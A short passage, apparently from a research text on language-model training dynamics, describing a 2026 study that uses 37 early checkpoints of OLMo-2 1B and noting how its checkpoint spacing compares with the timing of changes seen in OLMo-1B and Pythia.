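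Better checkpoints are now available for the early period. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000, covering about 76 billion tokens. The spacing of roughly 2.1 billion tokens is fine enough to show whether changes cluster at 4 or 33 billion tokens, as in OLMo-1B. But the first checkpoint after step 0 comes at 2.1 billion tokens, when Pythia's readout is already partway through its reorganisation.
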